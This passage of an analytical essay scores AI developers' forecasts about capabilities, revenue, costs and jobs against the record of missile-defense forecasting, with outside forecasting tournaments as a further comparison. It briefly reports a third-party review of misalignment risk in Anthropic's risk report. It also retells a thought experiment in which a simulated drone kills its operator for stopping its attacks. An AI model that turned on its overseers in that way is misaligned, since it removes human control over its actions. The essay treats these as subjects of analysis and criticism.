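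The second review covered misalignment, the possibility that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also thought the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited abilities. They called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto this review but made no redactions.

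Anthropic's public August report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR concluded that this understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have told readers more. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There it put the figure slightly under two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

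The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI may accelerate progress before the company has to do more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock listing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected rather than those it already had.

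METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work, about 15 interviews and a large amount of internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

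Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier progress had looked slower than it was or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

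METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the extra speed. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of roughly 1.8 (1 + 0.8 × 1). So Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" may have been literally correct about AI's contribution, even if the company's overall progress had doubled. Readers of the public report would still have thought the threshold was further off than Anthropic's own estimates implied.

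The company erred toward modesty, which is unusual for a forecaster with a stake in the outcome. That stake may also explain the error, since a higher figure would have brought the threshold closer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that, in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the results, and all ten may fail.

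Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capability research. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, and one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. METR admits that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. Its estimate is still better than a developer's word alone.

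### Revenue, users and margins

Business forecasts should be easier to score because accountants measure the results, but several different figures are called revenue.

Run-rate revenue, which companies often call annualized revenue, is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a growing company's run rate is larger than its revenue over the past year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was on track to exceed $40 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, while its target for actual revenue that year was $30 billion.

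The two companies also record sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic reports gross revenue, recording the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. For some of these sales, OpenAI reports net revenue, recording only the share it keeps. Axios reported that switching to net would cut Anthropic's revenue figure by 6 to 10 percent.

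Anthropic has beaten its revenue forecasts by a wide margin. In summer 2025, Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati of The Information reported that the company projected 2025 revenue of $2 billion in its base case and $4 billion in its optimistic case. Early in 2026, it projected that sales would quadruple that year to as much as $18 billion, according to Sri Muppidi of The Information, which implies about $4.5 billion for 2025. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17 billion in the third quarter, a total of $33.3 billion. Even after a 10 percent cut for accounting, that is about two-thirds more than its highest forecast for the full year.

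If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue matches its third-quarter revenue, its 2026 total will be about $50 billion, close to the $55 billion it had projected for 2027. But growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

OpenAI's results are closer to its forecasts, though a little below them in 2026. Its 2025 revenue was roughly the $13 billion it had aimed for. It missed an internal revenue target for the first quarter of 2026, when revenue was $5.7 billion. Second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, so it needs $17.6 billion in the second half to reach its $30 billion target for the year. If revenue keeps growing by 18 percent a quarter, it will total about $17.2 billion in the second half, slightly short of what OpenAI needs, so the target is still within reach. OpenAI also missed its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. Nine months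 after that deadline, it reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both planned for slower growth in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calculated that Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. Anthropic forecast fourfold growth or less, and OpenAI budgeted for about 2.2-fold. OpenAI's growth did slow, but Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier.

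Cost forecasts have turned out worse. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. OpenAI forecast a gross margin of 46 percent for 2025 and got 33 percent. In December 2025, Anthropic expected 40 percent for the year, ten percentage points below its earlier goal but up from minus 94 percent in 2024. Muppidi, who reported these figures in The Information, attributed OpenAI's shortfall to cloud server costs that grew faster than revenue.

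Restating the margins as costs makes them comparable with the weapons data. OpenAI expected to spend 54 cents to serve each dollar of sales and spent 67, or 24 percent more than forecast. Anthropic expected to spend 50 cents and spent about 60, or 20 percent more. These overruns are about as large as those on 1950s cargo planes, though the AI forecasts covered a much shorter period.

Anthropic has also pushed back when it expects to bring in more cash than it spends, from 2027 to 2028. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but lost $567 million in the third, mainly because it had to buy expensive computing at short notice.

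### Jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Altman gave similar warnings that summer without a firm date. A year later both softened their views. Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" and had expected more entry-level jobs to be gone by then. Amodei argued that when AI does 90 percent of a job, people do the remaining 10 percent and get much more done. In *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs forecasts*, Rogelberg (2026) pointed out that their companies were both preparing to sell stock to the public.

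The timing is suspicious, because a company that wants ordinary people to buy its shares has reason to stop predicting that it will put them out of work. But the evidence also supported a change of forecast, since the Yale Budget Lab had found no significant change in the mix of occupations since late 2022. Either honesty or self-interest could therefore explain the new forecast in May 2026.

Altman may have conceded too soon. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so it is still open, whatever he now says about it.

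### Results by type of claim

The table sorts the forecasts by what they were about. A forecast is "exceeded" when the result went well beyond what the forecaster promised.

| Type | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | 2025 | Miss |
| Technical | McLau, 2024 | 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model solves a millennium problem | 2025 | Miss, by about 11 months |
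| Technical | Schrittwieser, 2025 | Models work alone for eight hours | Mid-2026 | Roughly met for software |
| Technical | OpenAI, 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Met |
| Technical | OpenAI, 2025 | "Very small discoveries" | 2026 | Exceeded |
| Product | Altman, January 2025 | Agents join the workforce and change companies' output | 2025 | First half met, second half probably not |
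| Product | Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code | September 2025 | Miss; true at Anthropic a few months late |
| Product | OpenAI | One billion weekly ChatGPT users | End of 2025 | Miss |
| Economic | OpenAI | $13 billion of revenue | 2025 | Met |
| Economic | Anthropic, early 2026 | Up to $18 billion of revenue | 2026 | Exceeded within nine months |
| Economic | Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | May 2030 at the latest | Open; he has softened it |
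| Cost | OpenAI | Gross margin of 46 percent | 2025 | Miss: 33 percent |
| Cost | Anthropic | Gross margin of 50 percent | 2025 | Miss: about 40 percent |
| Cost | Anthropic | Positive cash flow | 2027 | Postponed to 2028 |

Developers have been least accurate about cost. Every cost forecast in the list was too optimistic, as cost forecasts for weapons usually were. Their product forecasts tended to assume that customers would change their habits faster than they did. Their technical forecasts erred in both directions, usually by months, and the clearest recent error was excessive caution. Anthropic forecast far too little revenue, while OpenAI was about right.

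*2025 in AI predictions* scores 12 forecasts about 2025. Ten were false or mostly false, one was partly right, and one, from the well-known skeptic Gary Marcus, was correct. The list is too selective to support a success rate because, according to the roundup, the people who make notable predictions about the near future are the ones who already expect AI to be impressive. Only a few of the 12 forecasts came from people who ran or worked for AI companies.

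The earliest of several forecasts tends to be too early, just as the lowest of several bids tends to be too low. Suppose five well-informed people honestly guess when something will happen, with errors that have a standard deviation of two years. Even if the five are right on average, the earliest guess, which is the one that makes headlines, will on average be about 2.3 years too early.

Later events also affect which forecasts get quoted. Amodei's 90 percent forecast became famous because it had a short deadline and a round number, and OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" is worth quoting mainly because the proofs that followed were so large. Revenue projections are a somewhat better sample because companies have to produce them every year, even when they have nothing striking to say, but outsiders see only the ones that leak.

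## How outside forecasters of AI have done

A reader who distrusts an AI developer's forecast still needs an alternative, and the obvious one is the judgment of people who gain nothing from being believed. Since 2021, several groups have collected forecasts from outsiders, with numbers and dates, and enough of the dates have passed to check whether these forecasts are more accurate than the developers'.

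### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked 169 people 172 questions about subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Some were specialists in those subjects, and the others were "superforecasters", people who had ranked near the top in earlier contests to predict world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

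Four of these results concerned tests of AI. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for high-school students. AI reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

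| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had no obvious stake in AI, and they did worse than the experts on all four. Anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have been wrong on all of them, so it is safer to count one large error than four independent ones.

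The same two groups were much too hopeful about clean energy. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

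The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and energy. This made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about energy, and the two groups' scores were nearly identical over all the resolved questions. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about progress in their own subject, which would help their accuracy in some subjects and hurt it in others, but two fields are too few to prove this.

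The Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. If a score was 40 last year and is 50 now, the first rule predicts 50 for next year and the second predicts 60. Individual participants failed to beat either rule, though neither requires any knowledge of the subject. The choice of questions favored the rules somewhat, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

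Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat extending the trend. Extending the trend is therefore a good minimum standard for any forecaster, whether a developer or a critic.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had seen a similar pattern in an experiment that ran from 2021 to 2023, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarizes. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, the superforecasters more so. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Steinhardt and Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, gave the most realistic probabilities. Some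 outsiders therefore did well, but a strong record of forecasting world events was a poor guide to who would forecast AI well.

### The AI Digest survey

The website AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analyzed the results. AI Digest found most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a neutral sample. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

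| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
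| FrontierMath | Very hard math problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a year in which some scores doubled or tripled. The largest miss was on Cybench. Many respondents had reasoned that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because such scores would bring scrutiny, and this attempt to correct for the developers' self-interest made their forecasts worse.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2 percent to about 24 percent. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 percent too low, and those made after were about 10 percent too high. The overall median fell between them, almost exactly at the actual result.

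The respondents did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion because it used OpenAI's revenue from the previous August. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure, but it grew almost fivefold.

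The forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The median respondent expected 2 percent, and the actual share was about 0.6 percent. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse from medium to high, and it did.

Respondents could add a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the true answer. On the two coding and research benchmarks, RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 87 percent of the ranges contained it. On revenue only 58 percent did, so their revenue forecasts were overconfident as well as too low.

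Epoch AI suggested that the respondents had less good data to extrapolate from when forecasting effects in the world. That is probably part of the explanation, but revenue did have a record of past growth. That growth sped up, and extending a trend cannot predict a speedup.

Neither the survey nor the 2022 tournament helps much in choosing whom to trust about the distant future. In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. In the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on risks by 2100.

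### An investor's scorecard

Nathan Benaich, who invests in AI companies, publishes the annual State of AI Report, which ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. He has a financial stake in the field, but unlike most such forecasters he publicly grades every prediction. Of the 69 predictions from 2018 through 2025, 33 were scored as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses, a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits.

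The State of AI Report's predictions from 2025 had two hits, five partial hits and three misses, the worst result apart from 2018's. The report grades its own predictions, which leaves room for generosity. For example, it gave partial credit to a prediction that opposition to data centers would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections, even though the November elections had not yet taken place.

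Benaich's record through the 2024 predictions also varies by subject. With half credit, he scored 75 percent on what companies in the industry would do, 63 percent on research, 44 percent on hardware, and 38 percent on both geopolitics and investment. The investment score is low for an investor, but he made only four predictions in that category, so one more hit would have raised it by 25 points.

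Many of Benaich's misses got the direction right but the date too early. In 2023 he predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. He graded it a miss in 2024, and spending later passed that level. Weapons sponsors also tended to predict too early, but Benaich set a deadline and did not move it.

His hit rate is a poor measure of his judgment because he deliberately predicts unusual events. Someone who predicted every year that nothing surprising would happen would score better but be less useful.

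### The expert panel in 2026

The most ambitious current effort is a monthly survey that began in June 2025, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

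The panel offers a rough test of whether working in the industry inflates forecasts. Forecasts from industry, computer science, economics and policy differed little, and rarely by a statistically significant amount. The larger gap was between the whole panel and the heads of AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. By spring 2026 the panel's median expert, using a demanding definition, expected it around 2050. The company leaders have more to gain from being believed than their staff do, but they also see unreleased models, and the survey results don't show which explains the gap.

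The panel's early forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best model to score 14 percent in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The experts' error is smaller than the percentages suggest, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and a reader of the Institute's post pointed out that earlier models had solved three between them.

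METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model can complete at a given success rate. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80 percent success by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR measured an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Within 18 days of the survey's opening, the longest time horizon had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

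People who rely on trends had the same trouble. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, came third in the 2025 AI Digest survey. In January 2026 the longest time horizon at 50 percent success was about five hours. It had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied just under 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and forecast 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours.

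At face value, that is a doubling in about two months. METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model, so its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even so, Cotra concluded in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the forecast was much too low, and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Extrapolating the trend worked better than most people's intuition, but it gave forecasts that were too low once progress accelerated.

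AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* set a closing date of January 25, and final scores will not be available until the organizers judge the answers at the end of the year. The AI Futures Project, which studies scenarios of very rapid progress, helped design the survey. Despite their strong views about AI, three of its staff placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the 2025 round, though all three overestimated progress on at least one benchmark.

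### The Riemann hypothesis

Outside forecasters were most wrong where they had no trend to extend. In August and September 2025, the panel's experts gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving a millennium problem, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). One expert supported a low forecast by quoting the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes and had no AI to sell. He had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

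On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. Days earlier, the central estimate on Metaculus for when anyone would solve the problem had been 2035 (Häggström 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). A month earlier, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that many Metaculus forecasters do not keep their forecasts current, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

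The panel's official scores will not fully reflect this error. The Clay Institute recognizes a solution only after it has been published, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The question about 2027 will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", and the experts who gave it a low probability will score well.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helps run the panel, had noticed the two-year rule and gave only 2 percent for 2027, but he gave 40 percent for 2030, about twice the panel's median. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explained that the main reason was a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype, and he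 gave it more weight than he thought other forecasters had. The Riemann proof came from a different company, about four months after the date Hassabis had suggested.

Outsiders can also overcorrect after a surprise. In the week of the proof, a prediction market's odds that someone would settle P versus NP, another millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. Mowshowitz thought the old odds had been too low and the new ones were an overreaction.

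## Where the comparison between missile defense and AI holds and fails

The physicists who doubted SDI's beam weapons were right, but outsiders who doubted AI developers have often underestimated what AI would do. The missile-defense record should therefore lower confidence in AI forecasts only if AI shares the conditions that made SDI's forecasts wrong. AI shares some of those conditions, but it also has paying customers and quick results, which SDI never had.

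### Private briefings, a foreign rival and a moving goal

Edward Teller made his boldest claims for the X-ray laser in letters that outside physicists could not check. AI developers also make some of their claims in private. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke with Donald Trump by phone in January 2025, days before Trump's inauguration. The Japan Times (2025), citing three people familiar with the call, reported that Altman told Trump the industry would achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intelligence, during Trump's administration. Altman said OpenAI and two partners had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centers in order to reach AGI before Chinese competitors.

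At the public announcement on January 21, Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank was one of the partners, said that AGI was "coming very, very soon" (Bender 2025, *The Myth of AGI*). Son gave no date, but Altman's forecast has until January 2029 to come true. Private forecasts probably contain larger errors than public ones, because experts cannot object to a forecast they never hear.

The government classified much of the evidence about SDI, and AI companies keep some of theirs as trade secrets. Secrecy makes errors harder to catch, but the errors need not be optimistic. When METR compared one of Anthropic's public claims with the company's private figures, the public claim was too modest.

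The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that AI researchers have used a foreign rival to raise money since the 1950s. Their *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine* describes how Marvin Minsky and other founders of the field won Pentagon support during the Cold War with huge claims and little evidence. Bender and Hanna see the same practices today, aimed at investors as well.

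In the AI case, the rival is now China. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AGI could arrive by 2027 and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. Lawfare pointed out that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on that thesis. A US commission on China has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* objects that the promise of imminent AGI skews many other debates about how AI affects society.

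A rival can be real even when the person warning about it has something to sell. But rivalry changes how much evidence a funder needs. An official should pay for a program if

chance of success × loss avoided > cost.

If falling behind would cost 20 times as much as the program, a 5 percent chance of success is enough to justify funding it. The sponsor can then exaggerate the chance without changing the decision, so the official has little reason to check the estimate. This raises the expected error in the forecast, and it applied to SDI as much as it does to AI.

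SDI's goal shrank from making nuclear weapons obsolete to stopping about 200 warheads. OpenAI's definition of AGI has changed at least as much. monkfrom.earth, a personal blog, lists four versions. In 2018 OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. By December 2024 the test was roughly $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from their contract. Two months earlier, a joint statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison had described the definition as unchanged.

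The definition mattered because some of Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted only until OpenAI reached AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early. Taking AGI out of the contract removed that reason, but it also removed the need for a panel to check the claim. In September 2026, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When they asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

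Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. A year and a half earlier, many researchers had said much the same about company leaders' claims, according to Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*. This criticism is hard to answer when the goal is a "spiritual concept", because nobody can show that a developer has missed it. It is much weaker against a forecast of revenue or of a score on a fixed test.

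### Customers, tests and opponents

SDI's only customer, the government, was paying for a product that did not exist, whereas AI developers already have customers who pay them billions of dollars every quarter. A company that buys an AI model to write code finds out within days whether it can. This feedback should make claims about current products more accurate, but it helps less with claims about future ones, because investors, like Congress in the 1980s, are paying largely for things that nobody has built yet.

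Public release also lets outsiders test a claim. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model that it promoted as able to solve math problems and write scientific code. Scientists around the world shared examples of its invented facts and citations, and the demonstration lasted three days. Bender and Hanna rightly treat Galactica as a case of hype, but it also shows how fast hype about a public product can fail. By contrast, outsiders took about a year and a half to correct the Army's claims for Patriot.

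AI test results can still mislead. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) argues that abundant funding and short deadlines give AI researchers an incentive to exaggerate. Her example is Baidu, a Chinese technology company that cheated on a standard image-recognition test to use the result in its marketing. In her view, such practices leave the checking of claims to customers and regulators, who often lack the skills or access to do it.

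AI developers' forecasts can also be checked sooner than missile-defense sponsors' could, since many come due within a year or two. Early results expose bad forecasts but don't stop people from repeating them. Thais cites Elon Musk's claim in 2015 that self-driving was almost a solved problem, and a 2017 claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that "we can realize this vision right now". The writer Cory Doctorow complained in Pluralistic's *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* that people still believed self-driving cars were one year away after nine years of broken promises. Driverless cars did arrive, but years after their sponsors had promised them. Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

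AI software also gets the long period of use that David Parnas said missile-defense software would never have. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so users constantly find its faults.

Missile defense had an opponent with strong reasons to defeat it. Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* describes an earlier example from the Vietnam War, when the Pentagon built an "electronic battlefield" of surveillance and communications systems to find enemy fighters. General William Westmoreland thought it might prove as revolutionary as the tank, but the North Vietnamese responded with simple countermeasures, such as fake bridges that drew air strikes.

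Most uses of AI, such as solving math problems, involve no opponent trying to make the AI fail, so forecasts about them should contain less error than forecasts about weapons. This advantage disappears when the AI faces hackers or enemy armies. The Quincy Institute cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that found most small drones from American startups had failed in combat in Ukraine. The Nation (2025) saw no evidence that AI could help a missile defense stop hundreds of warheads hidden among decoys, although Golden Dome's supporters point to AI as a reason the system is now feasible. The missile-defense record is the right comparison for claims like these, and for a developer's promise that nobody will get around its models' safeguards, because people will try to do so.

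Funding also differs. Every year, Congress gave SDI much less than the administration requested, while AI developers have raised record sums. Developers are therefore less likely to miss their forecast dates for lack of money, and they cannot easily blame a shortage if they do. A long slump in investment would change both.

Finally, AI forecasters have measured trends to extend, which the sponsors of orbiting interceptors lacked. Forecasts based on trends can be too cautious, as Ajeya Cotra's was. Trends in test scores are much less useful for predicting how soon employers will reorganize work around AI, and developers' forecasts of that change have been too early.

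### Whether warnings are advertising

SDI's sponsors raised money by warning about Soviet weapons, whereas the heads of AI companies warn about their own products. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman asked AI laboratories in November 2026 to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence can get, with safeguards required before each step up.

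Doctorow thinks such warnings are a sales pitch. If AI threatens humanity, he writes, it must be "powerful and therefore valuable". He starts with a story that Tucker Hamilton, an Air Force colonel, told about a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from attacking. Hamilton later admitted that the simulation never happened and the story was a thought experiment. Doctorow notes that a drone that outwits its operator is frightening but also sounds like a formidable weapon.

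Doctorow borrows the term "criti-hype" from the scholar Lee Vinsel, who coined it for criticism that repeats the seller's boast. When critics accused Facebook of controlling people's behavior, they confirmed what the company was telling advertisers. Doctorow adds that fear of AI can lead to licensing rules that shut out open-source competitors, and that it distracts lawmakers from ordinary abuses such as discriminatory hiring.

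The opposing view is that warnings are against a developer's interest, because they invite regulation and may frighten customers. People with no AI model to sell also have similar fears. Most respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey saw a serious risk of catastrophe, and few could have profited from scaring the public.

Part of Doctorow's case has also failed. He thought AI was "mostly good for spam, party tricks" and small improvements in some creative work. That view is hard to maintain after Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that Levent Alpöge had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Doctorow's point about motive does not depend on that view, since a company can advertise a real danger as easily as an imaginary one.

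A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker stands to lose something by it. A speaker risks almost nothing by making a remark in an interview. A rule that delays the speaker's own next model could seriously hurt the speaker's company, but Altman and Brockman proposed an agreement among laboratories. If the others refuse, OpenAI may lose nothing, and if they accept, the limits could protect whichever company is ahead. A warning of this kind is weak evidence of sincerity, and it gives little information about when dangerous AI will arrive.

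### Which past cases to use

A forecaster's base rate for AI can depend entirely on which past cases they choose. The New Republic's *A.I. Won't Transform War. It'll Only Make Venture Capitalists Richer* casts doubt on AI weapons by listing Reagan's missile shield with the electronic battlefield and the networked warfare of the 1990s. An enthusiast would choose computer chips, which became faster and cheaper for decades, much as forecasters expected.

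An AI enthusiast can cite the high success rate that Albright found for forecasts about computing, and a critic can cite the much lower rate that Fye and colleagues found for technology in general. Even if both studies had defined success in the same way, the success rate to expect of AI forecasts would still depend on whether AI is grouped with computing or with technology in general.

Some AI forecasts, such as that chips will train larger models, resemble past forecasts about computing. Others, such as that AI will run a battle or replace an office, resemble forecasts about a weapon system. Forecasters can avoid picking the cases that suit their views by setting the selection criteria before they look at results. If they look for an AI program with dated goals, a sponsor that needed money and a foreign rival, one program from SDI's decade fits closely.

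### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, ran the Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts its cost at $1,000,417,775.68, based on records that Roland obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its support before Roland and Shiman finished it.

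Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve chips, computer designs and AI software together until they produced general machine intelligence. He expected useful applications to follow but did not want to name them in advance. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for military products. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Washington in the 1980s expected DARPA to show clear, near-term value to the armed services.

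Cooper prevailed, and the sales pitch was mostly about his products. The October 1983 plan promised a robot vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-planning software for the Navy. Yet in the draft from that May, these applications accounted for only $130.5 million of the $689 million first phase, or 19 percent, and most of the money was for Kahn's research.

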